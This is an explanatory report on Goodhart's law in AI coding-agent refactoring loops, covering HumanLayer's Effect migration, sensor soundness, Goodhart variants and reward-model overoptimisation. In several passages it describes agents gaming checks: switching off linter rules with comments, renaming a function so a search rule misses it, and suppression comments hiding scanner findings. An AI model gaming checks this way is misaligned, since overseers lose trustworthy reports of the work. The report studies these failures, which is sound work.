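# Goodhart's law in refactoring loops run by AI agents

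## How an agent refactors code in a control loop

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with an aim once people use it as the target. The usual examples come from public life. A school that judges its teachers by exam results, for instance, can raise those results without improving education. The law also applies to software, now that programmers let AI systems rewrite existing code in repeated cycles.

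In a refactoring loop, a tool counts the places where the code breaks a rule, an AI agent changes some of them, and the tool counts again, until it finds none. The team hopes the rewriting will lead to, for example, fewer crashes or code that is easier to change. Such results are harder to measure than rule violations, so the count serves as a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the intended property.

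### Refactoring, migration and coding agents

Refactoring means changing the internal structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same. For example, a programmer might split a 300-line function into ten short ones, or move a calculation that appears in five places into one place. Martin Fowler, who wrote a well-known book on the technique in the late 1990s, defines a refactoring as a change that makes software "easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behavior". Programmers can roughly test the last part by running the program on the same inputs before and after the change and comparing the results. Nobody really finds out whether the code is "cheaper to modify" until somebody has to modify it.

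Fowler's method of refactoring relies on small steps. Each step changes little and leaves the program working, so it is less likely to go wrong, but a long series of them can add up to a large restructuring.

Migration means moving existing code to another language, framework, library or type system (the rules for what kind of data each part of a program accepts). It often looks like one refactoring repeated in hundreds of places, since the program should keep doing what it did before. But a team usually migrates because the new library or language offers something the old one lacked, and the program gains it only where someone uses it.

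Refactoring is repetitive, so it is tempting to hand it to a coding agent, a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands such as a project's tests. The essay *The Coming Loop* distinguishes two loops. In the inner loop, the model calls a tool, receives the result and calls another, until it produces a final answer. In the outer loop, other software checks whether the work is finished and, if not, sends the agent back with a new message or a fresh session. The outer loop is the one that matters for Goodhart's law, because the whole system works towards the signal that ends it.

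Outer loops became fashionable in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* traces the trend to a few prominent engineers, including Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Cherny said that he no longer prompts Claude himself and that his job is now to write the loops that prompt it.

Agents usually deliver their work as pull requests, which are proposals to change a shared body of code. Colleagues review the lines to be added and removed, and then someone merges the change into the main version or rejects it. An agent can easily write more than colleagues can read. Kyle Mistele (2026), a co-founder of the coding-agent company HumanLayer, discussed this problem in *Loop Engineering from first principles*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. He gave a 40,000-line pull request as his example of where an unguided loop ends up, and pointed out that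 nobody wants to read one. His remedy comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a changing system towards a desired state.

### The parts of a control loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. Someone sets it to 20 °C, which is the set point, the value the loop should reach. Its thermometer is the sensor. If the thermometer reads 17 °C, the error is the difference of three degrees. Based on that error, the controller switches on the furnace, which is the actuator, the part that makes the change. Then the thermometer takes another reading and the cycle repeats.

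Other things also change the temperature. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list doors opening and closing, the weather outside and the number of people in the house. Engineers call these disturbances. The loop can cope with them without any information about doors or weather because it keeps measuring the temperature.

A boiler on a timer, by contrast, burns for an hour each morning however warm the house is, because it gets no temperature reading. Mistele describes a similar way of running a coding agent as "blind". A script gives the agent the same prompt over and over. The best-known technique of this kind is Ralph, introduced by the developer Geoff Huntley, although Mistele grants that the best Ralph loops do apply control theory.

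Programmers have long used control loops. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, compares the state its operators asked for with the actual state and acts to narrow the gap. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* says that the system may never reach a stable state, and that this does not matter as long as the controllers can keep making useful changes. A migration loop, by contrast, should end when the backlog is empty. The reading therefore guides the next step, and the team also relies on it to know when to stop.

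The thermostat's thermometer measures only the air around it. If it hangs above a radiator, it will soon read 20 °C while the bedroom stays cold, even though every part of the loop is working.

### HumanLayer's migration to Effect

HumanLayer is moving its remote procedure calls (RPCs) to Effect, a TypeScript library. RPCs are functions that run on a server and that other programs call over a network. In Effect, an operation's type can list the errors it may produce, which makes it harder for a programmer to forget one. According to Mistele, the team first used Effect in code prone to race conditions (faults that appear only when operations finish in a certain order), liked it, and decided to use it in the rest of the codebase. He put the backlog at 150 procedures.

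The parts of the thermostat carry over as follows.

| Part | Thermostat | HumanLayer's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | 20 °C | no unmigrated procedures |
| Sensor | thermometer | a search rule that finds unmigrated procedures |
| Controller | switch that turns the furnace on or off | script that picks the next procedure |
| Actuator | furnace | coding agent |
| Disturbance | open door, cold night | colleagues who add procedures in the old style |

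The sensor is ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its structure. It parses the code into a tree of grammatical parts, and a rule describes the shape to look for in the tree. A plain text search for the old way of declaring a procedure might also match comments that contain the same words. TypeScript projects commonly use a linter, a program that reports violations of coding rules, but a comment in the code can switch off a linter rule at that spot. Mistele remarked that any TypeScript developer has watched Claude do this. He chose ast-grep partly because its rule is outside the linter's configuration, so comments meant for the linter don't affect it.

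A scan gives about fifty fields for each match. A script keeps only four of them and sorts the matches in a fixed order, so the lists from two scans differ only where the code differs.

That property matters for the next step, which is to stop the backlog from growing. Suppose the loop migrates *k* procedures a day while colleagues add *d* new ones in the old style. If *n* is the count, then

*n*(tomorrow) = *n*(today) − *k* + *d*.

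With *k* at one, adding an old-style procedure every other day doubles the length of the migration, and adding one every day means it never finishes. So the workflow scans the main version once and stores the sorted list as a baseline in version control, the system that records every change to the code. A check compares every new pull request with the baseline and shows whether the request adds an unmigrated procedure. The 150 old procedures may stay for now, but new ones have to use Effect, which reduces *d* to zero if everyone respects the check. Mistele calls this a "disturbance dampener" and admits that it doesn't correspond neatly to any part of a control loop.

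The controller can be a few lines of script that take the first procedure on the list. With slightly more logic, it can take the smallest one instead, to keep the risk of each change low. An agent could also make the choice, or choose and migrate in one step, but Mistele thinks nobody should give an agent a job that ordinary deterministic code can do.

The agent then receives the name of the procedure and a "skill", a file of written instructions for this kind of task. Before the agent starts, HumanLayer's engineers also write a few examples by hand for it to follow, which they call golden patterns. In Mistele's view, agents replicate patterns, and without local examples they fall back on the library's documentation and whatever the model learned from the internet. When the agent finishes, a script saves the change and opens a pull request with the agent's closing message as the description.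 Mistele recommends running the loop on a service the team already has, such as GitHub Actions, which can start a script on a schedule. Each daily run goes through the loop once, so the team finds one small pull request in the morning.

The team found the first version so annoying that they switched it off. Whenever the agent made a mistake, somebody had to fetch its branch (its separate copy of the code), correct both the code and the skill, and send everything back. In the revised version, a reviewer starts a comment on the pull request with "/iterate". The workflow then gives the agent the proposed change and all the comments, with instructions to fix the code and record the lesson in a feedback file. Every later run loads that file into the agent's instructions. Because the file is in version control, the team can see how its guidance has changed and undo a bad addition.

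In control theory terms, the reviewer acts as a second sensor that can assess more than the code's structure, though how much reviewers actually catch is a separate question.

When people were travelling or busy with customers, the loop kept opening pull requests that nobody read, and these duplicated each other's work and conflicted. The fix was to label each pull request and have each run start by checking for an open one with the loop's label. If it finds one, the run stops before doing any work. Each loop can therefore have at most one open pull request, so the pace of the migration depends on how fast people review.

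Mistele estimated that the 150 procedures would take six months at one a day. This is a planning estimate, not a record of how long the work took. The loop would need about five months if it ran every day and about seven if it ran only on weekdays, provided that someone merged each pull request before the next run. Mistele considered six months much too long and suggested ways to speed up the work. The controller could pick three or five procedures at a time, perhaps with a fresh agent session for each, which he expects to be cheaper and more reliable, though he offers no measurements. Alternatively, the workflow could run four times and give one pull request to each of four colleagues, which would require raising the limit of one pull request.

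GitHub runs a similar loop. An entry in its *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes jsweep, an agent that cleans one JavaScript file a day in a folder of old helper scripts. It starts with files containing the comment "@ts-nocheck", which turns off type checking for the whole file. A script can count those comments instantly, but it takes longer to find out whether the types in a cleaned file are any good.

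### What the rule counts and what the team wanted

Mistele says HumanLayer is migrating to Effect because it helps with error handling and instrumentation. Instrumentation is code that records what a program does as it runs, so that engineers can later see where it was slow or failed. The ast-grep rule only counts procedures that still have the old form, so it measures neither error handling nor instrumentation.

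The number of rule matches can fall without the error handling improving. Suppose a procedure fetches a customer's invoice. If anything goes wrong, such as a lost database connection or a customer number that doesn't exist, the procedure returns the message "something went wrong" and logs nothing. An agent could translate this into correct Effect code with a single catch-all that returns the same message. The rule would no longer match, and the count would fall from 150 to 149, but the engineer on night duty still couldn't tell what caused the failure.

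By the strict definition of refactoring, the agent has done well, since the behaviour hasn't changed. This seems to make a refactoring loop awkward for improving error handling, which does change behaviour, at least when something fails. An agent that preserves all behaviour will also preserve the faults the team hoped to remove.

Mistele recognized this difference and suggested that the controller could consult telemetry, the data that running software sends back about itself, and choose the procedures with the most errors or the least instrumentation. In his diagram, the data comes from Sentry, a service that collects errors and traces (records of each request's path through the system). The agent would then receive the procedure along with data on what is wrong with it, so that it could improve the code instead of translating it line for line. He described this as something one could do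 "to get really clever" and did not claim that HumanLayer was doing it.

The proposal seems to improve on me-too translation because it gives the agent error records to work from. It uses these records to choose procedures and instruct the agent, but it doesn't change the sensor. A procedure still leaves the list as soon as its code stops matching the old pattern, whether or not its errors become less frequent.

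There is some reason to worry about error handling in particular. *The Coming Loop* says that loops already port code astonishingly well, but that current models add fallbacks where they should make the bad state impossible. A loop amplifies this habit because each round can add another small defence, until the system looks more robust but is harder to understand. If that is right, agents are good at the part of HumanLayer's migration that the rule counts and weaker at the part the team cares about. However, the essay is based on one developer's experience and includes no measurements.

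Mistele reports no failure of this kind in the talk. The troubles he describes are the tiresome corrections and the pile of unread pull requests, and his remark about Claude and the linter is a general one. He also gives no figures for errors or instrumentation before and after, so the talk doesn't show that the migration achieved its purpose either. The case is useful because the person who built the loop named both the count and the aim, and the two are clearly different.

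*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on Fowler's website that also treats tests and linters as sensors for agents, leaves open the related question of whether a sensor that never fires indicates good code or poor detection. The same question applies at the end of a migration, when the scan returns the empty list the team was working towards and the loop has nothing left to do.

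## What a count of zero shows and what it leaves out

A team can conclude from a count of zero that its code has the intended property if the sensor counts every possible breach of that property. If the sensor misses some kind of breach, the count can be zero while that breach is still in the code.

None of this depends on how the agent behaves. The gap belongs to the sensor and exists before the loop makes its first change.

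### Missed violations and false alarms

A checking tool can miss a real flaw, which is a false negative, or report something that isn't a flaw, which is a false positive. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) uses the terms this way for static analysers, which examine code without running it. Some of these tools only match patterns in the text, as HumanLayer's rule does, while others trace how data moves through a program.

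False positives are easy to notice because somebody reads the list, opens the file and finds that the code was fine. A false negative isn't on the list, so finding one means searching through code that the tool didn't flag.

Only false negatives weaken the conclusion that a count of zero means the harmful code is gone. Suppose a tool reports all the harmful places in a program and twenty harmless ones. If it later reports nothing, the harmful places are gone. The false positives still create unnecessary work, because the agent must rewrite twenty pieces of good code before the count can reach zero.

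Programmers call a tool sound or complete depending on which of these errors it avoids, but they disagree about which word means which. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. The secure coding guidance from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) reverses these meanings, so a complete tool finds every violation and a sound one raises no false alarms. A vendor that promises a "sound" checker could therefore mean either. From here on, this report uses Meyer's definitions, which are the common ones among people who build program verifiers, so a sound tool is one that misses nothing.

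A tool is sound only with respect to a particular property. Meyer gives the example of a tool that looks for dead code, which is code that can never run. If the tool only warns programmers about untidy code, wrongly marking a live function as dead is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If a compiler uses the result to delete dead code, the same mistake makes the analysis unsound, because the compiler will remove something the program needs.

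HumanLayer's rule might likewise be perfectly sound for "no procedure has the old form" and unsound for "every procedure handles its errors well".

### An invented migration of 150 procedures

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the backlog size, which comes from HumanLayer. Suppose none of 150 old procedures handles errors well. The search rule finds 135 of them but misses the other 15, which are declared through a helper function, because nobody thought of that form when writing the rule.

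The loop runs until the agent has rewritten all 135 procedures. 108 of the new versions handle errors better. The agent translated the other 27 line for line, and they still hide the cause of every failure. The rule now matches nothing, but 15 + 27 = 42 procedures lack the property the team wanted.

| | Before the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without better error handling | 150 | 42 |
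| Of these, counted by the rule | 135 | 0 |
| Of these, not counted | 15 | 42 |

The migration has clearly helped, as 108 procedures are better than they were. The mistake would be to read the zero as 150.

Before the loop started, the rule would have done well in a test. Its recall, the share of real violations it finds, was 135 out of 150, or 90%, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, was 100%. At the end, its recall was 0 out of 42, and its precision was undefined because it reported nothing.

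At that point the team needs a different figure, the share of procedures passed by the rule that are really fine. Meyer uses this share as a numerical measure of soundness. Here it is 108 out of 150, or 72%. The scan doesn't measure it, so somebody would have to read a sample of the finished procedures to estimate it.

### A thermometer that reads two degrees high

Control engineers face the same problem when a sensor has a constant error, or bias. In their slides on control system design, Goodwin, Graebe and Salgado (2000) warn that any significant defect in the measurement will significantly affect performance. With one common type of controller, the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

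Let *x* be the true temperature of a room and *b* the thermometer's bias. The reading is then

*y* = *x* + *b*.

The controller has no access to *x*. It subtracts the reading from the set point *r* and acts on the error *e* = *r* − *y*. A proportional-integral controller sets the heating power *u* from the present error and from the sum of all past errors:

*u*(*t*) = *k*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *k*ᵢ ∫ *e*(τ) dτ,

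where the integral runs from the start to the present moment, and *k*ₚ and *k*ᵢ are fixed numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts. Engineers call the second term integral action.

The integral prevents the loop from settling at any reading other than the set point. If the reading stayed half a degree below it, the sum of past errors would grow every minute and the heating power with it, so the temperature would rise.

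In *Integral action*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Boyd compares controllers for a heated plate. One reacts only to the present error, with a gain of three. By the formulas in the notes, a constant disturbance then leaves a quarter of the temperature error it would cause without control. With an integral term, the remaining error is zero if the loop is stable, but Boyd notes that too much integral action can make the temperature swing back and forth or even run away.

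If the loop does settle, then *y* = *r*. Replacing *y* with *x* + *b* gives

*x* = *r* − *b*.

For a thermometer that reads two degrees high, *b* is 2. With the set point at 20 °C, the reading settles at 20 and the room at 18. (An ordinary household thermostat, which only switches the furnace on and off, has no integral term. Its room would hover around 18 instead.)

If somebody leaves a window slightly open, the controller adds heat until the reading is back at 20 and the room is back at 18. The loop fully corrects for the window. It doesn't correct for the bias at all, because the controller calculates its error from the biased reading, so a stronger furnace would only bring the room to 18 degrees sooner.

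A migration loop has something like integral action. Merged changes stay in the code, and the loop keeps adding to them while the count is above zero, so it can stop only at zero. Let *x* be the number of procedures that really lack better error handling, and let *b* be the error in the rule's count, so that the count is *x* + *b*. The set point is zero, so *x* = −*b* when the loop stops. In the invented example, the rule ends up counting 42 too few, so *b* is −42 and *x* is 42.

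The comparison fails in one respect. The thermometer was off by two degrees throughout, but the rule's count was 15 too low before the loop and 42 too low after it. The loop added the other 27 by turning procedures that the rule could match into faulty ones that it couldn't. A team therefore can't measure the rule's error once, before the migration, and subtract it at the end.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

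A tool that measured error handling directly would avoid the problem, but Rice's theorem limits what such a tool can do. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever stops. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

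The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains a procedure declared in a certain form. A tool that parses the file, like HumanLayer's, can determine this exactly.

Behaviour is harder because no tool can always tell whether a procedure will ever swallow an error, meaning discard it without leaving a record. Suppose such a tool existed, and let *Q* be any calculation that has nothing to do with errors. A procedure that runs *Q*, then causes an error and discards it, swallows an error exactly when *Q* finishes. The tool could therefore tell whether any calculation finishes, which Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do.

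The theorem rules out a tool that is right about all programs, but a team only needs one that is right about its own. Ordinary business code, such as a procedure that fetches a customer's invoice, is unlikely to contain an unsolved mathematical problem. Meyer points out that anyone can write an analyser that correctly judges loops that obviously stop or obviously don't, and that existing tools can settle the question for very large classes of programs.

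A tool may also be unable to determine whether code breaks a rule, and a conservative checker treats all such cases as violations. For example, a checker meant to guarantee that a program never divides by zero could flag every division except those by a fixed number other than zero, such as "total / 12". If it flags nothing in the whole program, no division by zero can happen. But it also flags "total / count" when the line above has already made sure that the count is positive. This is because it checks a stricter property of the program's text, which it can decide, instead of the program's behaviour.

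A sound tool can raise too many false alarms. Meyer observes that a tool that rejects every program is sound but useless. He considers a missed error worse than a false alarm, but says that false alarms are what make an analyser fail in practice, because people won't search through many irrelevant warnings for the few that matter. An agent can work through any number of warnings, but it will also rewrite any number of harmless divisions, and each rewrite could break something and gives a colleague another change to read.

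Most tools that analyse whole programs therefore give up some soundness on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by researchers in program analysis, says they know of no realistic exception. A typical gap is "eval", a JavaScript function that runs a piece of text as code. An analyser may assume that "eval" does nothing unless it can work out the text beforehand, although nearly all large JavaScript programs use it. The piece calls such tools "soundy", meaning sound apart from some features that experts know about, and asks researchers to state clearly what their analyses ignore. It also describes the type system of TypeScript, the language HumanLayer uses, as unsound but very useful. A TypeScript program that compiles without errors may therefore still have type errors when it runs.

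Many refactorings, however, are supposed to keep the code's behaviour the same, so Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle. How easy the code is to read and modify depends on its text, and the theorem doesn't prevent a tool from measuring that. The difficulty is defining "easier to modify" precisely enough to count it.

### When zero does prove that the work is finished

Some aims are narrow enough for a tool to check completely. Suppose a team wants to remove an old function for sending email. It could search the code for calls to the function, but the search would find only the forms of call that somebody thought to look for. The team could instead delete the function and compile the program.

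In a statically typed language, the compiler must match every name to a declaration. Once the declaration is gone, any remaining direct call causes an error, however oddly it is written, so a program that compiles has no direct calls left. A search rule misses any call written in a way the team didn't anticipate, but the compiler reports it as an error.

In the invented migration, the team could delete the library function used to declare all the old procedures. The 15 procedures that the rule missed would then fail to compile, and the agent could rewrite them too. The 27 poor translations would still compile, since they use Effect correctly. Deleting the function would therefore prove that the migration was complete, but not that the new code handles errors well.

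Even this proof covers only the code that the compiler checks. A JavaScript or TypeScript program can build a function's name as a string at runtime and call the function by that name. *In Defense of Soundiness* lists such computed names among the features that JavaScript analyses commonly leave out. Other callers may be in a different repository. With remote procedure calls, the caller could be an old version of an app on a customer's computer, which the team won't compile again.

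Such calls fail, which may be unpleasant for the customer but shows the team that a caller remains. But an old function that still works could stay in use for years after the count reached zero.

### Findings that a comment hides

A tool can also detect a violation and leave it out of its report, usually because a comment or setting suppresses it, as when a comment switches off a linter rule. Suppressions have a legitimate use, and conservative checkers make them more necessary. If a tool flags a harmless division, a programmer can rewrite the line or mark it as an exception. But once a tool accepts exceptions, a report of zero means only that there are no violations except those someone chose to hide, so its guarantee depends on every one of those choices being right.

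*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines this problem, among others, in twelve open-source security scanners, most of which combine a language model with conventional code analysis. Evron helps maintain two of them. He points out that an empty report can mean that the code is clean, that the model misjudged a flaw, that the flaw never reached the model, or that a later step removed it from the results. The report usually looks the same in all four cases. When the software around the model loses a flaw, Evron calls this a structural false negative, and a more capable model would not prevent it.

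Suppression comments cause such losses in two of the tools. One is Cisco's ai-deep-sast, which relies on an existing scanner called Semgrep. By default, Semgrep ignores a finding if the line carries the comment "# nosemgrep". Semgrep has an option to disregard these comments, but Cisco's tool doesn't use it. The tool flags the Python line "return eval(data)", which runs whatever code is in "data", but stops flagging it when someone adds the comment, even though the line is just as dangerous. The tool's reports mention neither the suppression nor the number of hidden findings.

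The other case is raptor, one of the tools that Evron helps maintain. It overrides Semgrep's suppression comments, but a marker in the code can still suppress warnings in its optional scan for compiler warnings. Evron calls this gap narrow because users have to turn the scan on and raptor still reports the flaw if one of its other engines finds it. A different part of raptor handles the problem better. It looks for suppression markers and, where it finds one, doesn't treat a lack of compiler warnings as evidence that the code is safe.

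Evron found both gaps by reading the tools' source code, and he makes no claim about how common they are. Two tools out of twelve is too small a sample for a failure rate. The examples do show that a comment in the code being checked can make a scanner hide a finding. Evron's principle is that a scanner should treat text in that code as data and never as an instruction. Applied strictly, this would also stop programmers from dismissing false alarms with comments, as they usually do, so the team would have to keep its list of exceptions somewhere else.

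His test for whether a tool has disclosed a loss is also useful for refactoring loops. The tool's report or another documented output must include either the name of the hidden item or a count of skipped items that a user can trace to that item. A log message or a drop in the total is not enough.

A refactoring loop normally relies on a total, such as the number of violations a linter reports. If that number falls from 150 to 149, the agent may have fixed a violation or added a comment that suppresses it. A second count, of suppressed violations, would distinguish the two, because it rises only when the agent adds such a comment.

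## Four ways a measure and its aim come apart

In the hypothetical migration, the search rule reflected the state of the codebase fairly well before the loop ran and poorly afterwards, although nobody had changed the rule. Goodhart's law describes this kind of decline, which can happen in several ways.

### From monetary policy to any measure

Goodhart made his remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it for control. For example, a central bank may find that interest rates and the amount of money in the economy have moved together for years. If it then sets interest rates to control the amount of money, banks and their customers may find new ways to lend and borrow, and the old figures stop being a useful guide.

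In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) explains that Goodhart meant real regularities. They depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, so they can fail when those institutions change. People easily mistake this for the warning that a correlation may be a coincidence.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social statistics. He argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a number, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In a codebase, Campbell's law would mean both that the count becomes misleading and that the code itself gets worse.

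Most people quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used this wording in a 1997 article about auditing in British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the law in 1996 and Strathern with making the new version popular. It is catchier than Goodhart's sentence and makes a stronger claim, because it drops "tend to".

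None of these versions explains how a measure fails. In a December 2017 blog post, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe them in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and note that several often occur together. The refactoring examples below are invented.

### Regressional: the best score is partly luck

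Picking the highest score partly selects for errors that raised the score. Suppose an agent writes many versions of the same module, a language model rates how easy each one would be to modify, and the team keeps the version with the highest rating. Some ratings will be too high and others too low, and the winner's is probably too high.

Let *V* be the true value of a version, *e* the error in its rating and *M* the rating itself, so that

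*M* = *V* + *e*.

Suppose *V* and *e* are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winning version has a rating of 3. Since *V* and *e* have the same distribution, they contribute equally to the rating on average, and together they must add up to 3. The average true value of versions rated 3 is therefore

E[*V* | *M* = 3] = 1.5.

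The selected change is worth half its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for means of zero becomes

E[*V* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*e*)).

With an error variance nine times that of the true value, a rating of 3 would be worth only 0.3.

This effect is disappointing but not dangerous, because versions with higher ratings are still better on average. In the example with equal variances, only about 2% of the versions rated 3 are worse than the average version. Versions rated 4 are worth 2 on average, so the team should still take the highest-rated version, but expect it to be worth less than its rating. For the versions rated 3, a second rating with an independent error would average 1.5, which is their average true value.

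The table gives the results of stricter selection under the same assumptions.

| Versions kept | Average rating | Average true value | Correlation of rating and true value among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

As the correlation falls, the rating becomes a less reliable guide to which of the remaining versions is better, but the true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

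Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Whether it counts as Goodhart's law is debatable, because no regularity has collapsed. The expected true value is half the rating both before and after selection.

### Extremal: outside the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a measure leads to cases where its old relationship with the aim no longer holds. Suppose a team's functions are between 20 and 300 lines long, and the shorter ones have always been easier to modify. The team tells an agent to reduce the average length, and the agent keeps going until the average is three lines. A programmer now has to open forty functions to follow how one invoice is calculated. The team was right that shorter functions were easier to modify in its original codebase, but that codebase had no three-line functions.

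Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. People may have approximated a complicated relationship with a simple one, such as "shorter is better" for a curve that bends at around thirty lines. Or the relationship may change at some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's range.

Further optimisation can do harm in extremal Goodhart, but not in the regressional example. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes both kinds as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. In the function-length example, the team could have stopped at thirty lines. But the average length doesn't show where to stop, so somebody would have had to try modifying the code along the way to find out.

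### Causal: changing the measure without changing the aim

A measure can also predict the aim well without influencing it. Suppose a team notices that it repairs failures faster in modules with many log messages. Engineers wrote those messages after investigating earlier failures, so they understood the modules well. An agent then raises the number of messages by adding one to every function. Nobody understands the code any better, and the useful messages are now harder to find.

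The number of messages would have worked as a measure if the team had used it only to identify well-understood modules. The correlation failed because the agent produced messages without the understanding that used to come with them.

Manheim and Garrabrant give an example of causal Goodhart in which a teacher changes students' grades without changing what they have learned. Similarly, a comment that suppresses a linter warning removes the warning without fixing the code. They also point out that causal Goodhart doesn't require a false belief. A correct model of the wind can help someone place a windmill, but building many windmills in one area changes the wind.

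### Adversarial: when someone responds to the measure

In adversarial Goodhart, the failure comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant use a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more snakes than before.

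If a refactoring loop rewarded an agent for the number of violations it removes instead of the number left, the agent could add violations and then remove them. Counting the violations left prevents that but not other tricks. For instance, if the agent can read the search rule, it could give the old declaration function a new name that the rule doesn't match.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, the incentive changes the agent's goal from *G* to *G* + *M*, where *M* is the measure. How much harm this does depends on *G*. A programmer who will have to maintain the code next year has reasons besides the measure to keep it in order, but a coding agent may not if its training mainly rewarded passing checks.

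Adversarial failures can work through any of the other mechanisms. Renaming the function is also a causal failure, since it changes only the count. In practice, adversarial failures differ because the adversary adapts. Adding the new name to the rule permanently fixes a careless programmer's mistake, but an agent optimising the count may find another name.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The calculated regressional effect was mild partly because normal distributions almost never produce very large values. Rating errors may instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values remain fairly likely. Most errors could be small, but occasionally a version might contain a phrase that makes the rating model rate it far too highly.

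A version with a rating of 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the true value and the error are both standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two fairly rare values are together much more likely than one extremely rare one.

Now suppose the likelihood of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size. An error of 10 is then 16 times rarer than an error of 5, but a true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a true value of 0. A version rated 10 is therefore about 17,000 times as likely to have a true value of 0 and an error of 10 as to have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, so the rating is almost certainly a mistake.

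Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. As the team accepts only higher and higher scores, the average true value of what it accepts falls back to the average of all candidates, provided that:

- the true value and the error are independent, and the true value has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it;
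- the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that for some *p* greater than 1, *t*ᵖ × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*e* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows.

They also prove the opposite result for light-tailed errors. Stricter selection raises the average true value without limit if P(*e* > *t* + 1) / P(*e* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite mean but no upper limit. Normally distributed errors meet the first condition.

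"Catastrophic" may sound worse than the proven result, which is that the selection effort is wasted but the outcome is no worse than picking at random. The discussion under *when is goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the same mathematics, compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task completely loses its ability to do an old one but doesn't do the old one much worse than chance.

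In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a true value that has a fixed maximum. When the measure's errors are exponential, which puts them between light-tailed and heavy-tailed, the true value rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, the true value first rises and then drops sharply to where it started. They conclude that selecting too strictly can backfire even with a good measure. Their rule of thumb for power-law errors is to keep at least about the top half of candidates if the overall correlation between measure and aim is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

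They also find that heavy-tailed errors do little harm if the true value has an even heavier tail. If a few rewrites are extraordinarily good and large rating errors are even rarer, the top ratings go to the best rewrites.

Even when errors have light tails, stricter selection can stop helping if the error isn't independent of the true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the rating is exactly right for very good and very bad versions, but has a large, normally distributed error for ordinary ones, whose true value is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero for every version. Yet extreme ratings go almost entirely to ordinary versions, because a large error is much more likely than a very high true value. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. It should be 1, since an ordinary version with a value of 1 needs the smallest error to reach a given high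 rating, but stricter selection stops helping with either limit.

### Measured curves of proxy and true score

The best-known measurements come from training chat models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the chat model's answers for the reward model's score. That score is the proxy, and what people actually prefer is the aim.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements to draw a curve is expensive. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised answers for the proxy scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chat model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep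 the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the chat model itself changes to produce higher-scoring answers.

They measured optimisation by KL divergence, a number for how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the gold score *R* follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,

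*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. In the first formula, it peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best choice would be the top answer out of about 150. The top answer out of 60,000 would lose a third of the gain.

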